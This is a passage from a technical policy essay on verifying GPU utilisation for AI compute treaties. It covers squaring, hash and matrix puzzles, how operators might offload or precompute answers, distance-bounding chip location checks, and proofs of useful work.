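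The T4 was probably not working at its limit either. Monfared and colleagues also plotted run times for up to 2,048 chains and up to 2²¹ steps, on an axis that ends at about 35 seconds. If the plot includes the run with 2,048 chains and 2²¹ steps, and the program was the same, eight times as many chains took at most about 3.5 times as long. The T4 could then perform at least 2.3 times as many squarings per second as it did with 256 chains. An operator would need about 160 desktop cores or nine Cryptophage FPGAs to match that rate with a 2,048-bit modulus.

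A limit of 5.2 seconds for 256 chains would also leave more than half of the T4's own squaring capacity free, so the verifier would have to base the limit on the card's peak rate instead.

Larger GPUs would be harder to match. An H100 can do several times as much integer arithmetic as a T4, but Monfared and colleagues published squaring times only for the T4. Ordinary processors and special circuits have also improved since 2019, so it is uncertain how they would compare with current GPUs.

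### What a time limit can exclude

Monfared and colleagues rate the squaring chains' resistance to outsourcing as medium. In an appendix, they argue that the chains scale poorly on clusters of ordinary processors, partly because the machines would have to communicate. But the chains in their design are independent, so different machines could work on them and communicate only to return their final answers.

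They also suggest adjusting the number of steps and the size of the modulus to favour GPUs. More steps lengthen the puzzle by about the same proportion on every device, so they do not change which one is fastest. They also help a distant device slightly, because the network delay becomes a smaller part of the total time. Changing the modulus may favour GPUs more, because a 2,048-bit squaring needs much more of an FPGA's circuitry than a 1,024-bit one, and if the verifier sends a new modulus each time, the operator has to rebuild any table of remainders like the one in Pearson's design. Experiments are needed to measure how far this would shift the comparison towards GPUs.

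Faster hardware can imitate the timing of slower hardware. A device that finishes early can wait before answering, and the operator knows how long to wait because squaring times vary so little. Monfared and colleagues suggest that deviations in either direction may indicate offloading, but waiting hides the early finish from the verifier, so a time limit excludes only machines that are too slow.

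Assuming a 2,048-bit modulus, a 5.2-second limit for the batch above excludes a desktop computer with a few cores. It also excludes a single FPGA of the kind that solved LCS35, which would need almost 19 seconds. It does not exclude four such FPGAs or a large enough server.

Cost could still discourage an operator. Jane Street prices an FPGA card at $5,000, so the four needed to match one T4 would cost $20,000, far more than another T4. An operator would need 80,000 FPGA cards, costing $400 million, to answer for 20,000 T4s tested at the same moment. But if the verifier tested the GPUs one at a time, the same four cards could answer for each in turn.

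This cost argument is weaker under an agreement that limits AI chips. An extra GPU may then be worth much more to the operator than its price, because the operator would have to declare it but might not have to declare FPGAs or server processors. These are also easy to obtain. At the time of the competition, anyone could rent one of the FPGA cards from Amazon for less than $3 an hour.

A time limit can show that a GPU did the work only if the GPU is close to the fastest hardware available for the puzzle. Squarings do not meet this condition well. They barely use the tensor cores, and they consist of arithmetic on large whole numbers, at which ordinary processors and FPGAs can compete with GPUs.

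## Can other devices do the work instead?

Fewer other devices can compete with GPUs at the hash search and the matrix puzzle than at squaring, but the verifier still cannot tell from a correct answer which GPU produced it. The verifier sends the puzzle to a network address, and the operator can forward it to a machine elsewhere and pass the answer back. Monfared and colleagues say that preventing this is "central to the construction" of their tests. If the operator can still forward puzzles, the verifier's estimates of a chip's spare capacity no longer hold, because they depend on the chip having solved the puzzle alone.

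### Two slow GPUs look like one fast one

Suppose the declared GPU makes R₁ attempts per second in a hash search and a helper makes R₂. After t seconds, the declared GPU has found nothing with probability e^(−R₁pt), and the helper has found nothing with probability e^(−R₂pt). They search independently, so the probability that neither has found a solution is

e^(−R₁pt) × e^(−R₂pt) = e^(−(R₁ + R₂)pt)

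A single GPU that makes R₁ + R₂ attempts per second has exactly the same distribution of solve times as two machines that make R₁ and R₂. If messages between the two machines take no time, no statistical test can tell the two cases apart, however many solutions the verifier collects. Monfared and colleagues use this sum in an appendix to combine the threads of one GPU, but the derivation doesn't require the threads to be on the same chip.

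The two machines hardly need to coordinate. There are so many possible inputs that if they choose at random, they will almost never try the same one. In the matrix puzzle, the matrices for each attempt come from a chain of hashes, but hashing is so much faster than the multiplication that a helper can compute the chain up to its own share of the attempts.

The messages are also tiny. A 32-byte seed and a 32-byte digest together take about half a microsecond to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Offloading is possible even in the detailed version of the matrix puzzle, where the GPU has to return the whole winning matrix for checking, which is 4.3 GB with 32,768 rows and four bytes per entry. A helper of the same GPU model could report only the number of the winning attempt, and the declared GPU could repeat that one multiplication out of the thousand or so that the search takes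 on average. For data transfer to prevent offloading, every attempt would have to need a lot of data that the helper could not generate from the seed.

### How far away can the helper be?

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away, and another 100 to return. If a batch of squaring chains takes ten seconds and the verifier tolerates a 5% delay, the operator has 500 milliseconds to spare. That is ample time to send the work to devices on the far side of the Earth and get the answers back, even though real cables take longer routes and network equipment adds some delay.

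For the detour to exceed a 5% tolerance, the puzzle has to last less than 20 times as long as the extra round trip:

| Distance to the helper | Extra round trip in fibre | Longest puzzle that exposes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 km | 200 ms | 4 s |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.2 s |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 20 ms |
| 1 km | 10 µs | 0.2 ms |
| 100 m | 1 µs | 20 µs |

These figures apply only if the helper is exactly as fast as the declared chip. A helper that is 10% faster can use the time it saves on the calculation to cover travel time, which cuts the limit in the first row from 4 seconds to 1.3 seconds.

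Any allowance for network delay gives the operator more time to answer. If an honest reply normally spends 20 milliseconds in transit and the verifier allows 250 to avoid false alarms when the network is slow, the operator gains 230 milliseconds per answer. That is longer than the theoretical minimum for a round trip to the other side of the world.

The time a hash search takes varies randomly, so a verifier who looks only at the average time can easily miss the delay from sending the work to another device. A 200-millisecond delay adds only 2% to a puzzle that takes ten seconds on average. Even if the verifier made no allowance for network delay and the other device were no faster than the declared chip, a test of the average with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 27,000 solutions, or three days of continuous puzzles, to detect that delay 95% of the time.

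The quickest answers can reveal the helper much sooner. About 2% of honest searches end within 200 milliseconds, but no answer from the helper can arrive that early. About 150 solutions without one that quick are enough to flag the chip at the same 5% level. This check works only if the declared chip leaves the whole search to the helper. If it also searches for the first 200 milliseconds of each puzzle, which takes up about 2% of its time, the solve times look the same as an honest chip's. Shorter puzzles would increase that share, but ordinary network delays would then make up more of each measurement.

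### What the operator gains

An operator with a hidden H100 could do the prohibited work on it and solve the puzzles on the declared H100, so using one GPU to solve puzzles for another may seem pointless.

Puzzle solving is easier to move to other devices than training is. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange a lot of data, so developers put them close together on fast connections. Devices solving puzzles exchange almost no data. An operator could therefore use scattered GPUs, useless for a large training run, to answer the puzzles for a well-connected declared cluster that is busy training. The operator could also use devices that are poor at AI work but good at the puzzle, or rent GPUs abroad for the duration of the test.

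Occasional testing reduces the number of helper devices needed. Suppose the verifier tests each of 100 declared chips for 1% of the time, at independent random moments. On average, one puzzle is open at any time, and four helpers could cover all the open puzzles more than 99% of the time. If the verifier tests all the declared chips together, a few such helpers are no longer enough, but outside helpers that match the chips' combined speed can still answer.

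Monfared and colleagues accept that an operator may use another GPU of the same model. This is reasonable for a customer who wants an H100's worth of computing and does not mind which H100 provides it. A treaty verifier cannot accept the substitution, because the declared chip may have spent the time on something else.

### Making substitutes expensive

To guard against other kinds of hardware doing the work, Monfared and colleagues rely on tasks that favour GPUs. Their hash search uses Argon2id, a memory-hard function, which fills a block of memory with scrambled data and repeatedly reads from locations determined by earlier results. A device that stores less of the data has to recalculate the missing parts, which takes longer. The aim is to make memory the main expense, because a chip designer can make a hashing circuit far more efficient than a general-purpose processor but has to use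 much the same memory as everyone else.

The matrix puzzle relies on tensor cores instead. An ordinary processor can multiply the same matrices, but much more slowly.

A table in the paper rates how hard each test is to outsource. The last column below is inferred from how the tests work and does not come from the paper.

| Test | Rated difficulty of outsourcing | Main obstacle, according to the paper | Devices that could still answer |
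|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | High | Heavy use of memory and parallel processing | Other GPUs, including gaming cards |
| Matrix puzzle | Medium | Tensor cores | Other GPUs and specialised AI chips |
| Squaring chain | Medium | Many chains running at once | Server processors and FPGAs |
| Memory-residency test | High | Fast access to data in HBM | Another GPU with its own copy of the data |

The ratings are judgements. The matrix puzzle is described as having "very high outsourcing resistance" in the text beside the table, but is rated medium in the table itself. Monfared and colleagues argue that outsourcing often makes the response time longer or more variable, but they don't report running any of the three computing puzzles on an ordinary processor, a special-purpose chip or a distant GPU.

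The settings of the hash search also weaken the argument about memory. Each thread uses only 1 MB, which fits in a modern server processor's cache, a small and very fast memory next to each core. An operator's processor would therefore not need HBM to keep up the pace of a single search. The verifier could demand more memory per attempt, but this would slow the GPU too. A GPU is fast only when it does thousands of things at once, and a T4's 16 GB can hold about 16,000 simultaneous attempts at 1 MB each but only about 250 at 64 MB.

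### What happened to mining puzzles that resisted special chips

Cryptocurrencies have tried the same defence with large sums of money at stake. Bitcoin's hash function needs almost no memory, and chips built for it do thousands of times as many hashes per unit of electricity as a GPU. Several later currencies chose puzzles that need a lot of memory, to prevent specialised chips from gaining such an advantage.

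Ethereum started in 2015 with a puzzle called Ethash. Each attempt reads scattered pieces of a dataset of more than 1 GB, so a device's speed depends mostly on how fast it can read its memory. All attempts share one dataset, which avoids the trade-off in the Argon2id puzzle. Ethash held off commercial special-purpose machines for almost three years, until Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining equipment, announced one in April 2018 that could do the work of about six ordinary graphics cards. By the time Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, Bitmain had a machine that could replace about 20 top gaming cards and used roughly a third as much electricity per hash.

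Equihash resisted specialised machines for a shorter time. Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich designed it around finding matches in a long list of hashes, which is slow without a lot of memory. The currency Zcash adopted it in October 2016. In May 2018, Bitmain announced an Equihash machine with the output of more than ten high-end gaming cards that used not much more power than one card.

Biryukov and Khovratovich also designed Argon2, the family that includes Argon2id, with Daniel Dinu. It won a public competition for password-hashing functions in 2015. There is little evidence of how well it resists special-purpose chips, because no major cryptocurrency has relied on it for mining, so nobody has had the same reason to build one.

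Memory-hardness reduced the advantage of special chips from a factor of thousands to between three and about a dozen in these cases. That helps a cryptocurrency designed so that ordinary people can mine it. A verifier needs something stricter, because the operator only has to answer in time and may not care what the electricity costs.

The verifier can change the puzzle more easily than a cryptocurrency can, because it doesn't have to persuade thousands of miners. Monero, another currency, changed its puzzle several times to make special-purpose machines useless. Designing and manufacturing a chip takes many months, so a verifier who changes the hash function often enough could probably keep custom chips out. However, operators can reprogram processors, FPGAs and other GPUs much faster.

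Gaming cards are the most troublesome substitute. Many Ethash miners used them because they offer a lot of memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) for the price. NVIDIA lists about 0.94 terabytes per second for the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, and 3.35 for the fastest H100. If memory bandwidth alone set the speed of the hash search, four of these cards could replace an H100, and the verifier would see the same distribution of solve times. An agreement that counts only data-centre chips would not cover gaming cards.

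The matrix puzzle is better protected against offloading, because a device that can multiply large matrices quickly enough is usually useful for AI as well. An operator who uses such a device to solve puzzles gives up some AI capacity elsewhere. This limits the gain from offloading but does not remove it, since the devices solving the puzzles may be too scattered to take part in a large training run.

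### Measuring distance instead

A verifier can also limit how far away the answering device can be. In distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in 1993, the verifier sends an unpredictable challenge that the device can answer almost instantly, and times the reply. The signals there and back can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds must come from within 150 × t km. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the device is within 300 km.

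Reply time limits how far away the responding device can be, because the challenge and reply cannot travel faster than light. The operator can delay a reply to make a device seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless it could predict the challenge. If any computer can work out the answer, the verifier learns only that some computer is nearby. To learn whether the declared chip replied, the verifier needs a reply that depends on a secret only that chip holds.

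Distance bounding works poorly with utilisation puzzles because it needs an immediate answer, while a puzzle has to keep the chip busy for a while. Time spent on computation weakens the limit on how far away the device can be. A device that takes ten seconds to answer could be up to 1.5 million km away, about four times the distance to the Moon.

Running the two tests side by side does not solve this, because the declared chip could answer the quick challenges while a machine abroad solves the puzzles. A sound combination has to break the heavy work into short rounds, each with a fresh challenge and a deadline. For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take roughly a millisecond to multiply two matrices of about 8,000 rows. If the verifier had a trusted computer in the same building and tolerated a 5% delay per round, it could exclude an equally fast helper more than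 about 5 km away. The full matrices would take too long to send, so the chip would return digests, and the verifier would need a comparable GPU of its own to check them.

Nobody has tested such a scheme on working GPUs, and it would still miss a helper device in the next rack, because even at 100 metres the round trip in fibre takes one microsecond, while starting a program on a GPU takes several.

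### Chip-location checks in late 2026

The most active use of distance bounding for AI chips is enforcing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of them were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

The proposed check uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A landmark sends a challenge, and the chip replies using its unique cryptographic key. The key identifies the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the landmark. Relaying the challenge to a chip further away only adds to the delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, found the method hard to fool and precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than GPS. Scher and Thiergart also describe its precision as relatively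 low, and estimated in 2025 that the method would take two to four years to put in place.

It now seems closer than that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes it among methods that could be ready in about a year, and reports a successful but rudimentary prototype on H100s. It puts the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a total of under $1 million over several years for "several dozen" landmarks. The figures differ even though both papers attribute them to Brass and Aarne, so the cost of running the network is unclear, but either amount is small for a large chipmaker.

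Avellar and Grunewald also describe weaknesses in the method. An operator can use private fibre and fast connections to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can mislead a verifier who assumes typical internet speeds, although the signal still cannot travel faster than light. An attacker who takes control of a landmark can falsify the measurements. The method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, since they cannot answer until someone installs them and connects them to a network. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of chips and more landmarks near high-risk countries.

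Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any of them. But Feldgoise said that delay-based checks have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement.

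NVIDIA has begun to require a version of this technology. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies specialising in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses network delay and data from the servers.

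How much a hostile operator could interfere with Fleet Intelligence depends on where its evidence comes from. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it is a small program on the customer's own servers, not a tracker inside the chip, and that it sends operating data to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

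In early December 2026, American law did not yet require location checks. The proposed Chip Security Act would require the government to mandate a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of becoming law. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that, under the version a House committee passed in March, delay-based checks are only one of several options, alongside periodic inspections. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

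Reports also conflict on whether the industry considers tracking feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

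Even a perfect location check would not establish a chip's utilisation. A chip in Singapore can pass the check while training any model, and another machine can still compute its puzzle answers. The check would help a verifier keep an accurate list of chips, but the verifier would need a separate way to link the puzzle work to a listed chip.

### The fake GPUs at io.net

This problem has arisen at io.net, a marketplace that pays GPU owners to make their GPUs available for rent and promises rewards in its own cryptocurrency. In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to the network, according to its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid (The Block, *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*). The people behind them hoped to collect the rewards.

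Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two of the methods. Some participants used virtual GPUs that others sold for the purpose. Others used leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on the network's public display. The network had recently claimed more than half a million devices. After running tests, io.net counted 120,000 as verified, but that number was also inflated. Shadid eventually gave a figure of about 12,000 real, active GPUs that customers could combine into clusters.

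Neither outlet reports that a fake device solved a hash puzzle or had another machine solve one for it. The reported fraud involved false device records and virtual GPUs, so it is not evidence that anyone gamed the puzzles. It does show that a list of devices can be wrong by a factor of ten or more before anyone checks utilisation.

The company's help page *Proof of Work* describes an hourly test in which each device searches for a number that gives a hash of the required form. The test normally puts some load on the device for no more than 15 minutes per hour. It also checks whether the device has as much memory as its owner reported, because different models can have similar hash rates, so the speed of a hash search does not identify a GPU.

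A test like this can expose a device record with no hardware behind it, provided that no other device answers in its place. But if each test takes 15 minutes and the tests do not overlap, one GPU has time to answer for four device records every hour. Whether the hourly test could be used to count GPUs therefore depends on its timing, which the help page does not describe.

According to the page, a properly configured device may also occasionally run out of time by chance. Owners see an error if other work is occupying the GPU's memory, and io.net expects the whole device to be free while it is offered for rent. io.net's task is easier than a treaty verifier's, because any competing work on an unrented GPU breaks its rules.

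io.net wants to show that a rented GPU runs nothing but the customer's task. In another company page, *Business technical*, it calls its method "Proof of Time-Lock" and claims that the method can prove a GPU was "fully committed" to that task between two times. Despite the name, the page describes no time-lock puzzle of the kind that Rivest and colleagues invented. The method combines benchmarks of resource consumption with software that monitors containers (the isolated packages in which programs run) and removes foreign processes, backed by rewards and penalties. This may deter a supplier who wants to keep earning money, but the proof depends on software that runs on the supplier's own machine, where a determined operator could alter the data the software receives.

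## Can answers be prepared in advance or accepted without the full work?

If an operator offloads the work, another machine still has to do it after the challenge arrives. An operator who has the answer ready, or who can get a wrong answer past the verifier's check, avoids most of the work. A verifier can prevent both, but the published tests don't specify all the details needed to do so.

### What a fresh nonce guarantees

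A deadline is useful only if nobody can start the puzzle early. An operator who learns a ten-second puzzle a day early has 24 hours to solve it, so a device 8,640 times slower than the declared GPU is fast enough. The nonce prevents this because the answer depends on it. In the hash search, the GPU hashes the nonce together with each input it tries, so attempts with any other nonce are useless.

The operator must therefore be unable to guess the nonce. Monfared and colleagues build each challenge from a timestamp and a hardware-generated random number. The operator can predict the timestamp, so only the random number prevents guessing.

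The random part also has to be long. Twenty random bits allow only about a million challenges. If each takes ten seconds, 100 GPUs can solve them all in 29 hours, and at 32 bytes each the answers fill only 34 MB. The operator can then look up every later answer. Even preparing half the answers would let it skip half the work. With 128 random bits, there are 3 × 10³⁸ possible challenges, far too many to prepare a useful share.

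Each chip also needs its own nonce. If the verifier sent the same puzzle to 20,000 chips, one solution would work for all of them.

Monfared and colleagues also require the verifier to issue a new nonce as soon as it receives a valid solution. Otherwise the operator can keep searching with the old nonce and save the extra solutions for later. Suppose a chip can find one solution a second and the verifier requires one every two seconds, but uses the same nonce all day. The chip can search at full speed for twelve hours, save half of what it finds, and release the saved solutions over the next twelve hours while it does something else. The chip has done all the required work, but the steady stream of answers misleads the verifier about when it did that work. The statistical test from the hash search also fails, because the operator now chooses the gaps between answers.

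A nonce protects only the work that depends on it. An operator can still prepare anything that stays the same between challenges, such as the table of remainders that Pearson's squaring circuit used for its fixed modulus. (The memory-residency test is different, because there the operator is supposed to have the data ready in the GPU's memory.)

### Why squarings need a long random starting number

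For the squaring chain, the nonce also has to produce a starting number that is random and about as long as the modulus. The reason is that squaring preserves products. If g = a × b, then

g^(2^T) = a^(2^T) × b^(2^T) mod N

Anyone who has the answers for a and b can therefore get the answer for g with one multiplication. With N = 77 and T = 10, as in the earlier example, the answer for 2 is 16 and the answer for 3 is 4. Without any further squaring, the answer for 6 is 16 × 4 = 64.

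If the starting numbers are short, many of them are products of small primes, and the operator can compute the answers for those primes in advance. Roughly 3% of 64-bit numbers have no prime factor above about a million, and only about 82,000 primes are below that limit. A random 2,048-bit number almost never splits into such small factors.

Wesolowski (2020) states the standard security assumption as a game in *Efficient Verifiable Delay Functions*. The attacker receives the modulus N and may prepare for as long as is feasible. Someone then draws the starting number uniformly at random from the numbers below N, and the attacker wins by finding the answer in less time than T squarings take. The assumption is that no attacker has a realistic chance of winning. It doesn't cover starting numbers drawn from a smaller set, and Wesolowski warns that an attacker can compute the answers for a small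 set in advance.

Monfared and colleagues hash the challenge, take the remainder modulo N, square it, and take the remainder again. They don't give the length of the hash or the modulus. If the hash were 256 bits, a common length, and the modulus 2,048 bits, neither remainder would change anything, and the starting number would be the ordinary square of a 256-bit number, at most 512 bits long. Wesolowski's own example formula, read literally, has the same problem, since his notation makes the hash 256 to 512 bits long at typical security levels. In his proof, however, he treats the hash as if it picked a random element of the whole group. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, likewise treat it as an ideal random function.

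This gap probably does not break the puzzle in practice. Only about one 256-bit number in 30 million has no prime factor above four billion, so a table of prepared primes would rarely help. But the security argument no longer applies. The verifier can fix this by drawing a random number below N for each chain and sending it directly, which takes 256 bytes per chain, or 66 kB for 256 chains. Alternatively, the verifier can send a short nonce, which both sides stretch with a hash function to somewhat more than the length of N before taking the remainder modulo N.

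The starting numbers in a batch must also be independent of one another. If three chains started at 2, 3 and 6, the GPU would need to compute only two.

### When a single digest is enough

In Monfared and colleagues' main algorithm, the GPU returns a single 32-byte digest, which saves bandwidth because 256 squaring answers of 2,048 bits each would take up 66 kB. For squarings, the verifier can check the digest only by using the trapdoor or repeating every chain.

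The verifier can't check a hash search from a digest alone, even by repeating the work, because many inputs give a hash below the target and the verifier can't tell which one the GPU found. The GPU has to send the input itself, which is only a few bytes long.

A digest can be useful as a commitment, although the algorithm doesn't include this option. The GPU sends the digest first, and the verifier stops timing when it arrives. The GPU then sends the full answers and their proofs with no time limit, and the verifier checks that they match the digest. The operator cannot change an answer after sending the digest, because it would have to find different answers with the same hash. To save effort, the verifier can check a random sample of chains, chosen after the digest arrives. An operator who skipped 10% of the chains would avoid detection by a sample of 30 about 4% of the time.

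### The matrix puzzle, step by step

The matrix puzzle makes every hash attempt depend on a large multiplication. Monfared and colleagues define it as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. The GPU hashes it to get the first seed, and each later seed is the hash of the one before.
2. A fixed procedure expands the seed into two square matrices, A and B, with random-looking entries.
3. The tensor cores multiply them to get C = AB.
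4. The GPU hashes the challenge, the seed and the whole of C together. If the result is below the target, the attempt succeeds. If not, the GPU moves on to the next seed.
5. The GPU returns the number of the successful attempt and the matrix C.

The seed determines A and B, so the operator can't choose matrices that are easy to multiply, such as matrices full of zeros. The hash covers all of C, so the GPU can't stop after calculating part of it.

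As estimated earlier, a search with n = 32,768 rows takes an average of 1,024 matrix products, each requiring about 7 × 10¹³ operations. For each attempt, the GPU also has to generate about two billion matrix entries and hash the 4.3 GB of C. The tensor cores can't do this extra work, so the puzzle also loads the CUDA cores.

Sending C at one gigabit per second takes 34 seconds, almost half as long as the 72-second search estimated earlier. The commitment solves this problem too, because the GPU can send the attempt's number and hash immediately and send C after the clock has stopped.

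In 2025, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, and separately Braverman and Newman, described matrices with a trapdoor. The matrices look random, but the holder of a secret key can multiply them in little more time than it takes to read them. A verifier with the key could compute C itself, but it would have to generate the matrices and send them, because a seed that let the operator generate them would also reveal the key. Each pair is 4.3 GB at two bytes per entry, and the GPU needs a new pair for every attempt. Monfared and colleagues cite both papers but chose ordinary matrices and a different way to check the result.

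### Checking a product without repeating it

That method is Freivalds' algorithm, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector r, a single column of 0s and 1s. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is AB, the two are equal. Each of these products multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes 2n² operations instead of the 2n³ needed to multiply two matrices.

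For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the operator returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), and the verifier catches it. Two of the four possible vectors reveal the error.

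The same result holds for larger matrices. If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br). At most one of the two versions of r can therefore make the difference zero, so each round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. This bound holds only if the operator commits to C before the verifier draws r, because an operator who already knew r could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

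Each round needs three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 6.4 × 10⁹ operations for n = 32,768. Five rounds take about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly 2,200 times fewer than one full product and two million times fewer than the average search. The verifier also has to regenerate A and B and hash the 4.3 GB matrix, so its total work is larger but still modest.

### More than five rounds

Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, which accept a wrong product with a probability of up to 1/32. A matrix with a single wrong entry reaches that limit, because each round misses the error exactly half the time. Such a matrix could be valuable to an operator, who can change one entry in a correct product to get a new hash, and so a new chance to fall below the target, without another multiplication.

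Because the main algorithm doesn't count invalid answers, the operator can keep trying until one passes. Even a test that counts invalid answers as failures has to make an accidental pass very unlikely. Twenty rounds reduce the probability of one to one in a million, and forty rounds to one in a trillion. Forty rounds take less than 0.4% of the operations needed for one full product.

### Only one matrix may count as correct

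Rounding is a more serious problem because more rounds of checking don't fix it. In the experiments, the tensor cores multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. Each addition can introduce a rounding error, and the total error depends on the order of the additions, so A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even if the GPU did everything right. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either accepting small differences or using arithmetic that has no rounding.

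The first remedy, accepting small differences, undermines the puzzle because the verifier would accept every matrix close enough to the true product. The hash changes completely when a single bit of C changes, so one multiplication would yield a practically unlimited supply of acceptable matrices, each with its own chance of a hash below the target. Varying only the last bit of ten entries gives 1,024 versions, and C has a billion entries. The number of hash attempts would no longer show how many multiplications the GPU had done. This is an inference from the puzzle's rules, and Monfared and colleagues don't discuss it.

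Rounding the entries more coarsely before hashing would not solve the problem. Some entries would still lie so close to a rounding boundary that rounding them either way is acceptable. Even if only one entry in a million were like this, C would have about 1,000 such entries, and therefore about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable versions.

The second remedy does solve the problem. In a prime field, all numbers are whole numbers and the GPU keeps only remainders after division by a prime p, so there is exactly one correct C. Monfared and colleagues recommend a large prime but don't estimate how much computation it adds. Tensor cores have no circuits for remainders, but many of them can multiply 8-bit integers exactly and add up the results in 32 bits, which is enough for p = 251. With entries from −125 to 125, a sum of 32,768 products is at most 512 million, well within the 32-bit limit of 2.1 billion, and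 the CUDA cores can take the remainders at the end. A 31-bit prime takes much more computation, because the GPU has to split each number into four pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 16 multiplications instead of one.

The check works even with a small prime. If the verifier draws the entries of r from the whole field instead of only 0 and 1, each round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/p. With p = 251, four rounds reduce this to about one in four billion. A small prime therefore seems the better choice, although nobody has published measurements of this version of the puzzle. This version would also run the tensor cores in an integer format, while AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers.

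A verifier that wants to keep floating-point arithmetic can instead repeat the winning multiplication on its own GPU of the same model, with the same program and order of additions, and require the results to match bit for bit. The verifier does one multiplication for about every 1,024 that the operator does.

### Making the real workload the puzzle

All these puzzles take capacity away from permitted work. A proof of useful work would avoid this by turning the operator's own computation into the puzzle. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor wished for such a scheme in 1992, in the paper that introduced proofs of work as a defence against spam. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposes one for cryptocurrency mining. A miner would multiply the matrices that its AI model needs anyway, and this work would also earn it chances at a mining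 reward.

The miner chooses A and B, so it could choose matrices that are trivial to multiply. To prevent this, the scheme derives two noise matrices, E and F, from a hash of a fresh seed, A and B, and the GPU computes (A + E)(B + F). Because the noise depends on A and B, the miner can't choose A and B to cancel the noise. Afterwards the GPU subtracts AF + E(B + F), which leaves the product AB that the miner wanted.

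With fully random noise, the subtraction would need two more full multiplications. Komargodski and colleagues therefore use low-rank noise. E is the product of a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and a short, wide one with r rows, and F has the same form. With r = 64 and n = 32,768, multiplying by a narrow matrix takes 0.2% as long as a full multiplication.

Low-rank noise creates a new shortcut, however. If A and B contain only zeros, the GPU only has to compute EF, which also takes little computation. The scheme closes this shortcut by hashing the intermediate results instead of the final matrix. The GPU divides the matrices into blocks of r × r entries and adds up the products of the blocks one at a time, and each partial sum is a chance at the reward. For the sizes above, one multiplication produces 134 million partial sums. Each depends on two blocks that individually look random, even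 if A and B are zero.

Komargodski and colleagues claim an overhead factor of 1 + o(1), so the extra time becomes a negligible share of the total as the matrices grow. The share is still noticeable at practical sizes. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in a conference version of *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, tested five layers from the language models Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Their program was 7.8% to 34.3% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library. The largest layer had the smallest overhead, taking 28.25 milliseconds instead of 26.21. Compared with the multiplication code in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, their program ranged from 32% faster to 22% slower.

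The security of the scheme rests on an unproven conjecture that computing all the partial sums for two random low-rank matrices takes essentially as long as the direct method. The noise contains far fewer random numbers than a full matrix, so the partial sums are related to one another, and someone might find a way to use these relationships to compute them faster. Komargodski and Weinstein analysed one natural attempt and found that it saves nothing, but that doesn't rule out a better one.

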